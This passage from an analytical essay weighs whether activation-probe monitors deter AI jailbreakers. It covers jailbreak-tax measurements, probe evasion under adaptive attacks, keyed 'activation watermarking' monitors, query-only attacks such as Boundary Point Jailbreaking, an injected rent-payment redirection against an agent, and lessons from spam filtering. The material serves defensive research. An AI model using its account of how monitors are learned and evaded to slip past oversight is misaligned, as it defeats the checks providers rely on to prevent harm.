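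It is less clear that the probe detects harm. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited probes and text classifiers that check whether a described situation breaks a written rule. In one of their examples, a company keeps personal data for 400 days under a rule that requires deletion within 90. A text classifier correctly flagged the violation, but it also flagged the same case after the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one.

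The probe had the same weakness. Across 20 areas of regulation, its AUROC was 0.952 with the right rule and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from a different area. With the rule but not the situation, its AUROC fell to 0.563. The probe had evidently learned to recognise situations that sound like violations.

The researchers then built a harder test from 200 sets, each with two rules and two situations. Each situation broke one rule and complied with the other, so neither the rule nor the situation alone was enough to give the answer. The original probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the best probe trained on this data reached 0.67. A language model did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately, but scored 0.85 on a sample of the cases when it could reason step by step.

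These results come from open models and concern regulations, which are harder for a probe than weapons. A request for a nerve agent recipe is harmful under almost any rule, so a probe can do well there without taking any rule into account. On the regulatory cases, the probe did more than count words. A version trained only on other kinds of data scored 0.78, while a word-counting classifier scored 0.52. Averaged over eleven collections of unfamiliar data, however, both scored 0.728.

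An attacker can remove a correlate of harm and keep the harm, which is a problem for the coupling argument. If a probe responds to requests that sound like violations, an attacker needs a request that sounds different, and that change doesn't have to spoil the answer.

### Attackers who aim at the probe

A linear probe's score depends on w·x + b. To lower that sum by s, an attacker has to shift the activations by at least s/‖w‖ in the direction opposite to w. How much this damages the answer depends on how much the model relies on that direction. If a probe reads a layer with 4,096 activations, the activations can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. A model that carries the same information along several directions can lose the one the probe reads and still answer well.

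An attacker can't set the activations directly and has to find text that produces them. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested whether this is possible using prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads. The attacker knew everything about the model and the probe. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe caught all the ordinary injections but only 47.5% of those designed to evade it. The model still followed the planted instructions.

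The same evasive texts hardly affected a separate text classifier, which caught 62.5% of the original injections and 60% of the evasive ones. If the two detectors' misses were independent, at least one would catch about 79% of the evasive injections, though with more false alarms. The test didn't include attempts to evade both detectors at once.

Aremu and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with every monitor set to a false-positive rate of 1%. They used an automated jailbreak in its ordinary form and in a version redesigned to evade a monitor that the attacker had trained or downloaded as a stand-in for the real one.

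| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful answers missed, ordinary attack | Harmful answers missed, attack aimed at the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Monitor with a secret key | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The probe did better than both text classifiers until the attacker took it into account, then did worse than either. According to Aremu and colleagues, any probe an attacker trains on the same model finds much the same direction as the defender's probe, so attacks practised on one work against the other. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, because the attacker practised on a smaller relative of the text classifiers. Both classifiers are public, so a real attacker could practise on exact copies and would probably evade them more often.

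The last row is the researchers' own design. They retrained the model so that harmful replies move its activations in a secret direction, which lowered its scores on standard tests by up to about two percentage points. The 37% makes the design look better than it is, because an attacker who ignored this monitor altogether would evade it 68% of the time, so a defender should plan for the higher figure.

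Both studies used small open models, and production probes may be harder to evade. The probe in the injection test read a single layer, while Anthropic's reads all of them, and Cunningham and colleagues found that detection got worse when they used fewer layers. But Kramár and colleagues' methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that a significant reduction may be impossible. The coupling argument also applies less well to their probes, which read only the prompt and so can't monitor the model while it writes the answer.

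In November, Mitra announced that errors in the evaluation code had left the findings of *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) unsupported. The paper had reported in June that some activation-based defences failed against one kind of attack, and that a probe on the first few words of the reply largely fixed the problem. Only its theoretical argument remains, which is that a defence can't catch an attack whose activations fall within the range it treats as harmless. That is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether an attacker can keep activations within that range without spoiling the answer.

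The coupling argument is stronger when the monitor keeps changing. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training largely removed the harmful answers only when the researchers kept updating the probes. This suggests that the harmful content has to be somewhere in the activations, but a fixed probe can detect it in only one place. A provider can't update its probes nearly as easily as the researchers could, because it has to discover each new attack first.

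### The jailbreak tax, 2025 to 2026

These tests of probes recorded whether the model complied or whether its reply was harmful, but not how good the hidden answers were, so they could not detect a partial loss of quality. The measurements of t come from studies of jailbreaks that mostly target trained refusal and text filters.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, introduced the term and defined it as

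t = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

The researchers counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so t doesn't include failed attempts, which fall under the cost per use, c. They used harmless questions in biology and mathematics because few people can judge whether bomb instructions are correct. They made models refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers.

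Across eight kinds of attack, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. An attack's success rate was a poor guide to how much it damaged the answers. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the time, yet jailbreaking reduced that model's accuracy by up to 26%. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar losses, so there was no sign at the time that better models would avoid the problem.

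In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported large losses on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4. They tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, under two attacks of a kind that had beaten Anthropic's earlier text classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, so t is about 0.56 and 0.34. The formula understates the damage here because guessing among four options scores 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

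This result supports internal safeguards only by analogy, since both attacks were designed to evade filters that read text. It also weakens the case for preferring internal safeguards to text filters, because if evading a text filter already spoils the answer this badly, evading a probe can do less additional damage. Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably find new attacks that spoiled the answer less.

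Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic confirmed this within months. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at this setting outscored an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

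The contrast with the 2025 result probably reflects differences in the attacks as well as the models. The 2025 attacks that most degraded the answers substantially reworded the question, and no model can recover information that the rewording has removed. Many of the 2026 attacks left the question recoverable, and stronger models were better at recovering it.

| Model | Task | Normal score | Jailbroken score | Share lost (t) |
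|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | GPQA Diamond, first attack | 74.2% | 32.3% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4 | GPQA Diamond, second attack | 74.2% | 49% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond, average of 28 attacks | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | GPQA Diamond, average of 28 attacks | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | Planning DNA cloning, average of 28 attacks | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |
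| Claude Opus 4.6 without refusal training | Long biology tasks with tools, average of nine attacks | 58.6% | about 35% | 40% |

Timm and colleagues cite this study for the statement that the tax "disappears as model capabilities increase". The last two rows show that this goes further than the study does. Zhu and colleagues found that tasks requiring more reasoning tended to suffer more, though they call the pattern suggestive because it rests on five tests. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such pattern among mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. Tasks that require more reasoning may suffer more because small errors add up. If a jailbreak reduces the reliability of each step from 99% to 97%, the chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake falls from 82% to 54%.

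The 40% loss on long tasks is preliminary. The model was supposed to disguise the whole task, but between a quarter and three quarters of each run was in plain text, which a real monitor would probably have flagged. A full disguise might have reduced the scores further. But the researchers adapted attacks meant for single questions, and a more skilled attacker might lose less. The losses from individual attacks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

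Zhu and colleagues also tested whether harder-to-detect attacks produce worse answers, which comes closest to the trade-off the coupling argument predicts. They used an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time on the three models it guards. Accuracy fell by less than 5% on all three, and by about 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Across 135 versions of the attack, the classifier's score was almost uncorrelated with the damage to the answers (−0.07).

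Other attacks did trade accuracy for evasion. Some of the more complex ones evaded the classifier between 52% and 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. But attackers can choose their method and copy it from each other, so the smallest loss of accuracy among the attacks that work matters more than the average.

The paper describes the classifier in this test as reading the exchange, so this result, too, applies to probes only by analogy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method misleads the classifier without altering the question, so the model can still answer normally. Evading a probe that way should be harder, because anything that changes the probe's score has to change the model's activations. The injection test shows that a model can still do what the attacker wants after such a change, but it doesn't show how well the model would then answer a difficult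 scientific question.

### How far to rely on t

If finding a jailbreak costs $15,000 and the attacker has no other costs, the help at full quality has to be worth $15,000 when t is zero, about $15,300 when t is 2%, $16,250 when t is 7.7%, and $25,000 when t is 40%. In the illustrative population of attackers whose stakes run from $10 to $1,000,000, 63.5% would drop out with no tax, 63.7% at 2%, 64.2% at 7.7%, and 68% at 40%. So for questions and answers, the tax on a leading model now has almost no effect on who attacks it.

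The entry condition also contains v, the value of a full answer, which rises as models improve. If a new model's answers are worth twice as much and the tax falls from 33% to 8%, the value of a jailbroken answer nearly triples, from 0.67 to 1.84 times the value of a full answer from the old model. A tax that shrinks as models improve therefore gives the least protection on the most capable models, which could do the most harm.

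Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of leading models not count on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right for internal safeguards too, until someone measures the quality of answers that have evaded a good probe at a realistic false-positive rate. For single questions, a cautious developer should set t close to zero. For long tasks, t may well be substantial, but it varies so much between attacks that a developer would have to measure it for the specific model and task, using the best available attack. If internal safeguards deter attackers, they probably do so mainly by making a working method harder to find or quicker to expose, and both effects depend on how much an attacker can learn about the monitor.

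## What attackers can learn about a hidden monitor

The second argument for internal safeguards is that attackers have to guess how the monitor responded to each attempt. Someone attacking a hosted AI model sees only the reply, not the activations, the probe's score or the threshold. A spammer, by contrast, can open an account with an email provider and see which test messages reach the inbox.

In the Stackelberg models of spam, the sender sees the finished filter and picks the easiest disguise that gets past it. An attacker who faces a hidden monitor has to infer how it works from what the provider does. If the provider refuses flagged requests, the attacker learns the monitor's verdict on each attempt. If it answers and closes the account a week later, the attacker learns that something was flagged, but not which request. If it only records the flag, the attacker learns nothing.

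Hiding the monitor could also weaken deterrence, because a strict threshold deters only senders who believe in it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that the first mover's advantage disappears if the follower sees the move with even slight noise. A sender who was already sure of the strict threshold would dismiss any sign of a lenient one as noise, so the provider could relax it unnoticed. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* argues that this result holds only if neither side randomises, and that if the noise is small, there is still an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one, in which the follower sees the move perfectly. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* found that in many games about guarding targets, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy, so it matters little whether the attacker can observe it. This often fails when the attacker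 can hit several targets. A provider can probably keep most of the deterrence by publishing how much its monitor catches and hiding the details.

### Learning a filter from its verdicts

Lowd and Meek asked in 2005 how many test messages an attacker needs. Their attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the filter, only to find a cheap message that gets through. Let a(x) be what the attacker loses by sending message x instead of the ideal one, and let c(x) be 1 if the filter blocks x and 0 if it doesn't. The minimal adversarial cost is

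MAC = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0

A class of filters is "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if an attacker can always find a message with this minimal cost using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description. The class is ACRE k-learnable if the attacker can always get within a factor k of the minimum.

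Lowd and Meek prove two results for linear filters, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous and each change is penalized in proportion to its size, the attacker can get as close as they like to the minimum penalty. If the features are present or absent, as words are, and every change is penalized equally, the attacker can get within a factor of 2 of the minimum. The second result holds even though finding out whether a given word affects the verdict can be intractable.

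In the email example, the smallest disguise takes six words. The guaranteed factor of 2 allows up to twelve, which is more than delivery is worth, so the guarantee alone doesn't ensure a profit. Simulated attackers did much better than the guarantee. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 hand-sorted Hotmail messages and let the attackers change common English words. Over half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the smallest possible one, which in the example means about seven words and a profit of 3. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack took about 10,000 queries against one filter and 25,000 against the other. The attackers failed to get started in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

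The proofs assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of them, and knows how undesirable each change is. They also assume that the attacker starts with one blocked and one delivered message, and that the filter never changes and gives consistent results. Lowd and Meek left noisy and frequently retrained filters as open questions.

Later work went beyond linear filters. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers filters that divide messages into two regions, one of them convex. It shows how an attacker can evade such a filter with close to the smallest possible change to a message, without mapping the boundary between the regions, a task that is generally hard. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples,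 an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently learn a close copy. The proof assumes that the attacker sees each input in the same form as the classifier does.

### Inputs that the attacker can't set

A linear probe has the form that the first theorem covers, with continuous activations, a weight for each and a threshold. But an attacker on a hosted model can submit only text, which the model turns into activations that the attacker can't see or easily change. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that attackers may be unable to construct the inputs they want if they don't know how objects translate into features. From the outside, the monitor consists of the whole network followed by the probe, and that combination is far from linear, so the theorem doesn't apply.

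Even if a probe's coefficients are hard to recover, an attacker can evade it by finding a text that passes. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information about the coefficients. The example model has 46 layers of 4,096 activations, so its probe would have about 188,000 coefficients, and determining each to ten bits would take at least about 1.9 million verdicts.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found that an attacker can beat a hidden monitor by learning only whether each input was blocked. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) presents the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues also ran on Claude. Using only this information, the attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries and for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after about 800,000. Both systems used a separate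 model as the monitor, and a probe may well be harder to beat this way.

A cascade reveals less about the probe. Anthropic's probe flags about 110 exchanges for each one that the system refuses, and the user sees only the refusal. When a request gets through, the attacker can't tell whether the probe missed it or the second classifier cleared it. This makes the probe harder to study, but an attacker who wants only an answer can still go by whether the system refuses.

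Attackers with a copy of the model can practise on their own probe without sending any queries, as they did in tests by Aremu and colleagues. Keeping a probe secret therefore depends largely on keeping the model's weights secret, but the weights are stored on many machines and a provider can't replace them quickly.

### Adding a key

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is small, and its owner can replace it after a leak. An ordinary probe has no equivalent of a key, because its coefficients follow from the model and the training examples.

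The keyed monitor that Aremu and colleagues proposed in March 2026, called activation watermarking, is an attempt to supply a key. The key determines a random direction w for each monitored layer. The provider then retrains the model so that its activations h move towards these directions when a reply breaks the rules and away from them when it doesn't. For each token, the monitor computes

c = Σ (h·w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖), summed over the monitored layers

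The monitor measures how closely the activations line up with the secret directions and averages the result over the reply, giving later tokens more weight. It flags the reply if the average is above a threshold. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an attacker who practises on one key should learn little about another.

The assumed attacker knows the original model, the complete method and how the provider draws keys. They have unlimited computing power, can query the guarded model as often as they like and can build detectors with their own keys. They don't have the real key, the retrained weights or the monitor's verdicts.

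When the attacker had practised on another key, this monitor missed an average of 37% of harmful replies, and the rate varied from 24% to 59% between pairs of keys. Practising on four keys at once did not help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded all four detectors. Six of those 16 also evaded a fifth, which is again about 37%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from 18% to 61%.

| Ordinary jailbreak (none aimed at the monitor) | Missed by the probe | Missed by the keyed monitor |
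|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 33% | 46% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 86% | 67% |
| Translation into other languages | 62% | 34% |
| Automated search | 75% | 68% |

The key keeps attackers from benefiting from practice, but the detector is mediocre. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it misses between a third and two thirds of harmful replies. That false-positive rate is 20 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's cascade would refuse.

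Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the monitor or see inside it. This is a serious gap if a provider wants to use the monitor to refuse requests, because every refusal would show the attacker the monitor's verdict. Their results apply to a monitor that works silently. The design also falls somewhat short of Kerckhoffs's standard, under which only the key should need to be secret, because the retrained weights must stay secret too and replacing a leaked key means retraining the model.

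### Several monitors

A provider can also keep attackers guessing by choosing a monitor at random for each request. Vorobeychik and Li calculated how well an attacker could copy a mixture of two classifiers. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the provider uses one of them with probability p, the best copy gives the wrong verdict on a share

Δ · min{p, 1 − p}

The copy's error rate is highest when the provider uses each monitor half the time. But two monitors that are each wrong on 1% of inputs can disagree on at most 2%, so the copy is wrong on at most 1%. Randomising therefore hides less as the monitors get more accurate. In tests on email, the advantage of randomising faded as the filters got more training data. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that the defender should usually either split evenly between the classifiers, which suits targeted attacks, or always use the more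 accurate one, which suits indiscriminate attacks.

The formula averages over ordinary inputs, so it probably understates how much randomising helps against jailbreaks. Two monitors that agree on nearly all everyday requests can still disagree often on carefully disguised ones.

The alternative is to run every monitor on every request. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a game in which the attacker has to fool a main classifier without making any of K other monitors disagree with it too strongly. The experiment used 49 inputs that the main classifier rated safe after an automated attack. Each of the other monitors had a threshold that 5% of harmless inputs would exceed. The last column below shows the combined false alarm rate if the monitors' false alarms are independent.

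| Extra monitors | Evasive inputs caught | Combined false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 of 49 (93.9%) | 5% |
| 2 | 48 of 49 (98.0%) | 9.8% |
| 3 | 48 of 49 (98.0%) | 14.3% |

The third monitor added false alarms but caught nothing new. If the monitors' misses were independent, three monitors as good as the first would catch 99.98%. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, the provider would have to make each monitor less sensitive, so the 98% is an upper limit. The second monitor caught only two more inputs than the first alone, too few to say much about the size of the gain.

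These attackers weren't trying to fool the extra monitors. In a separate test with other models, Leong gave the attacker full access to both the target and one monitor. Of the 13 prompts that the target and monitor had both originally rated unsafe, six ended up below both thresholds. All the monitors in these tests read text. Anthropic's results suggest that a probe and a text filter may miss fewer of the same attacks.

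Running all the monitors catches at least as much on any single request as choosing one at random, but it takes more computation and raises more false alarms. If the provider chooses at random, an attacker's success depends on how often it chooses. Suppose a jailbreak gets past one of two monitors. If the provider chooses a monitor for each request, an attacker who keeps trying gets an answer on half of the attempts, on average. If it chooses once per account, the jailbreak works every time on half of all accounts and never works on the others, however often the attacker retries.

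### Refuse now or ban later

Refusing a harmful request at once prevents the harm but shows the attacker that the monitor caught the request. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary refusals help automated attacks improve from one attempt to the next.

Attackers can learn even more if a monitor explains why it blocked an action. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that check an AI agent's actions, such as payments, before the agent takes them. In one example, a user asks the agent to adjust the rent after a notice from the landlord, but an attacker has altered the notice to redirect the money. If the guardrail blocks the payment and explains that a new recipient has to appear in two records, the attacker can forge a second record. If it blocks the payment without giving a reason, the agent abandons the rent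 change that the user wanted.

Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time with silent refusals and 39.3% with hand-written explanations. Man and colleagues then trained a guardrail against an attacker that read all its messages. The guardrail learned to point to facts from the user's own request, such as the previous payment, and to avoid stating conditions that an attacker could fake. With this guardrail, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time, and agents completed 9.8 percentage points more honest tasks under attack. Most of the harm from explanations therefore seems avoidable, at least for agents whose guardrail has a trusted copy of the user's request. The gain in completed tasks does not apply when the user is the attacker, because there is then no honest task to complete.

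The provider can instead answer the request without revealing that it was flagged, and close the account later. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of an attacker's harmful requests, the provider closes an account at the third flag, and the attacker needs eight answers.

| What the provider does with a flagged request | Share flagged | Answers per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers it | 90% | 3.3 | about 3 |
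| Refuses it | 90% | 0.33 | about 24 |
| Refuses it, but the attacker has learned from refusals | 20% | 12 | 1 |

Refusing is ten times as effective as staying silent if the attacker learns nothing from the refusals. If the attacker learns from them how to avoid most flags, the attacker needs only one account, and the provider would have done better to stay silent.

Bans limit how much attackers can learn. AISI ran its attack on accounts exempt from enforcement, and notes that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts. If the system had flagged half of the 660,000 queries, banning each account after three flags would have closed 110,000 accounts. Few attackers could replace that many, although free accounts and stolen keys make replacement easier, and more efficient attacks will need fewer queries. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions,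 because this kind of search is hard to stop by judging each interaction separately.

For weapons, where a few answers may be enough, the provider should refuse at once and ban the account. Delay makes more sense for scams or spam, where one more reply does little harm and a longer record helps the provider find the operator's other accounts. A provider can also use an ordinary cascade to decide when to refuse, and a keyed monitor to decide silently which accounts to review. Attackers would then learn about the cascade but not the keyed monitor. Even a monitor that misses 68% of harmful replies would miss all eight replies only about 5% of the time if its misses were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because an attacker tends to reuse a disguise that works.

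Zhao and colleagues tested a version of the deception that Wu and colleagues propose, in which decoy answers replace refusals so that the attacker stops searching. In the best cases, this cut an attack's success rate from 94% to zero. The average reduction ranged from 11 to 61 percentage points across models, and one multi-turn attack still succeeded up to 80% of the time on some models. They report no loss for honest users, but they measured this with a general instruction-following test. A virologist whose legitimate question triggered the defense would get a plausible-looking answer with no useful content, which is worse than a refusal.

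### Honest users and outside testers

A ban harms an honest user far more than a single refusal does. Suppose the provider wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations at random. Someone with 1,000 conversations then has a 1.4% chance of collecting three false flags, so a rule that bans users after three flags would ban 14,000 out of every million such users. In practice, false alarms cluster on people who work with dangerous subjects, who would lose their accounts much more often. A provider therefore needs to review each case carefully before banning anyone, and to offer a way to appeal.

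Immediate refusals also burden cybersecurity defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused defenders more often when the defenders said they were authorised, possibly because attackers often make the same claim. Defenders handling a live attack have no time to reword their requests, while the attackers can use tools that never refuse.

Secrecy makes it harder for honest people to adapt. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the increase in a classifier's error rate when people have to guess the rule:

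price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess − error when they respond to the real rule

In the school example, the school wants families with more than 100 books and requires 150. If it hides the requirement and families guess 149, those that start with more than 100 but fewer than 150 books add only enough to reach 149. The school then rejects all of these families, even though it wanted them, because their guess was one book too low. In an experiment with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

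Hiding a monitor can help the defender, and against jailbreaks it often should, because an attacker who misjudges the monitor gets caught. Most users of an AI model never have to adapt to its monitor. Hiding it mainly hurts people with legitimate but sensitive requests, who can't tell what to change.

Hiding the rule can also make it harder for the defender to learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who see only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them. Depending on the case, the defender's worst-case number of mistakes grows roughly by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or k, where γ measures how slowly people's memory of old classifiers fades and k is the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same thing. With γ at 0.9, the first factor is 10. People who know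 the current rule don't bother with a disguise that can't work, but people who have to guess may try one anyway, and the defender sees less of what they were really like. These are worst cases, and the increase may be much smaller for an ordinary provider.

Outside testers need to know what they are testing. AISI could measure how well the classifiers resisted a long search only because its accounts were exempt from bans. A researcher without such an arrangement would probably lose access early and couldn't tell whether the monitor was strong or the provider had noticed the testing. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, which is that a provider could use covert monitoring to enforce rules that users might contest.

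A keyed monitor could ease this conflict. If only the key has to stay secret, the provider can publish the method, the rules it enforces and the false-positive rate, and give testers a copy of the system with a different key. With an ordinary probe, attackers could practise on any copy realistic enough for testing, so the provider has to trust everyone who receives one.

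## What changed the economics of spam

Most of the evidence so far comes from models and from tests in which researchers play the attacker. Email has a record of more than two decades of real attackers responding to defences. Spammers have faced text filters, blacklists, identity checks, and the loss of their hosting companies and bank accounts.

A defence can change how much spam people see, how much spammers send, or how much they earn, and these don't always rise and fall together. A better filter keeps inboxes clean, but spammers may send more to make up for it. Whether spammers quit depends mostly on how much they earn.

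### Filters and the replies to them

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a statistical filter that he had trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 honest ones. For each new message, it takes the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from neutral and combines them:

P = Πpᵢ / (Πpᵢ + Π(1 − pᵢ))

Two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 are enough for the filter to give an email a 99.97% probability of being spam. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. By comparison, a simple rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail.

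Graham expected good filters to end spam, not just hide it. To get past one, a spammer would have to tone down the sales pitch until the message looked like the recipient's ordinary mail. Fewer people would then respond, and by his estimate at most 15 in a million already did, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalogue. This is an early form of the coupling argument, except that evading the filter weakens a sales pitch instead of spoiling a model's answer. Graham also wanted each user's filter to learn from that user's mail, so that a disguise that fooled one filter would often fail on the next and spammers would have to keep devising new disguises.

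A year later, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that he was still catching over 99.7% of his spam. Spammers had started adding random words and passages from books, misspelling suspicious words and sending pictures instead of text. Some of these tricks backfired. Because legitimate senders don't write "V1agra", his filter gave it a spam probability of 0.9998, compared with 0.9848 for "Viagra".

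Most of the spam that he still missed consisted of a short, neutral note and a link. Graham saw this as a retreat, since every extra click loses customers. But it also showed a way around his argument. The website behind the link could make the sales pitch at full strength, and an ordinary filter never read it. Evasion cost the spammer some customers, but it didn't force the spammer to weaken the pitch itself. (Graham suggested that filters should follow the links and read the sites too.)

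In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, promised that spam would be "solved" within two years. According to CBS News' *Gates*, he was relying on methods that would require senders to solve a puzzle only a human could manage, have their computers do a calculation for each message, or pay the recipient if the message was unwanted. He thought payment would win in the long run. At the time, spam made up around 60% of email, up from 58% a month earlier, according to figures from the filtering company Brightmail in Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*.

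Late in 2006, Palant complained in *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) that his inbox had got much worse. Spammers were sending from botnets, networks of hijacked computers, and using random text and images to fool statistical filters. A filter that reads only text can't detect words in a picture. In 2003, Graham had found picture spam easy to catch because of the web code around it, but Palant reported that it was now getting through.

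Gates was badly wrong about how much spam people would send, but less wrong about how much of it they would see. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* quotes a security executive who told doubters to look in their inboxes. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* is more generous, noting that spam still used huge amounts of bandwidth but that people with modern filters noticed it much less. Spam's share of email kept rising, and a later Microsoft report put it at 97%, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

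### How fragile the filters were

Good results on ordinary spam didn't mean that a filter could withstand a determined sender. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many innocent words it took to get half of the blocked spam delivered. As in their study of queries, they trained two filters on Hotmail messages: a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the word weights together. With both set to a false-positive rate of 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. (They chose such a high rate partly because users had mislabelled some of the messages.)

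| What the sender uses | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely |
| Word counts from public texts | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The filter that was better at catching ordinary spam was much easier to fool once the sender could test messages against it. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages delivered can reasonably send 100,000 test messages. If the filter guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may be too many.

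Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. In their simulations, when the attacker added words found by sending test messages, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on the disguised messages, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as they had before the attack. But Lowd and Meek didn't let the attacker look for new words after the retraining, so their test shows only that retraining can make an old word list useless, and not whether it would keep working against an attacker who updates the list.

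Retraining also carries a risk, because spammers can influence what the filter learns. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment in which poisoned training data made a filter block more legitimate mail. Such errors could lead users to turn the filter off or the provider to relax it.

### What a million messages earned

Spammers rarely disclose their finances, so Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (*Spamalytics*, 2008) infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, to find out what spam earned. Some of the infected computers in Storm relayed orders from the operators' servers to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in messages that the spammers would have sent anyway, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site.

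The researchers followed 469 million emails from three campaigns in the spring of 2008. One advertised an online pharmacy. Another posed as an electronic postcard to trick people into installing Storm's own malware.

| Stage | Pharmacy campaign | Postcard campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
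| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The 28 sales were attempts to check out, because the copy of the pharmacy stopped customers before they could pay. They would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. With so few sales, chance could easily have moved the total by a third in either direction, and Kanich and colleagues warn other researchers not to apply the study's rates elsewhere.

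The large providers' filters kept nearly all of this campaign out of the inbox. Of every million pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' test accounts, about 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. If every provider had let through the same share as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the 347.6 million messages would have reached an inbox, and around 44% of those recipients would have had to click to produce the 10,522 visits. Unless many people clicked from their junk folders, most of Storm's visitors must have had much weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues also found many smaller email domains that seemed to have no effective protection. Gmail's filter could therefore protect Gmail's users almost perfectly without putting the spammers out of business.

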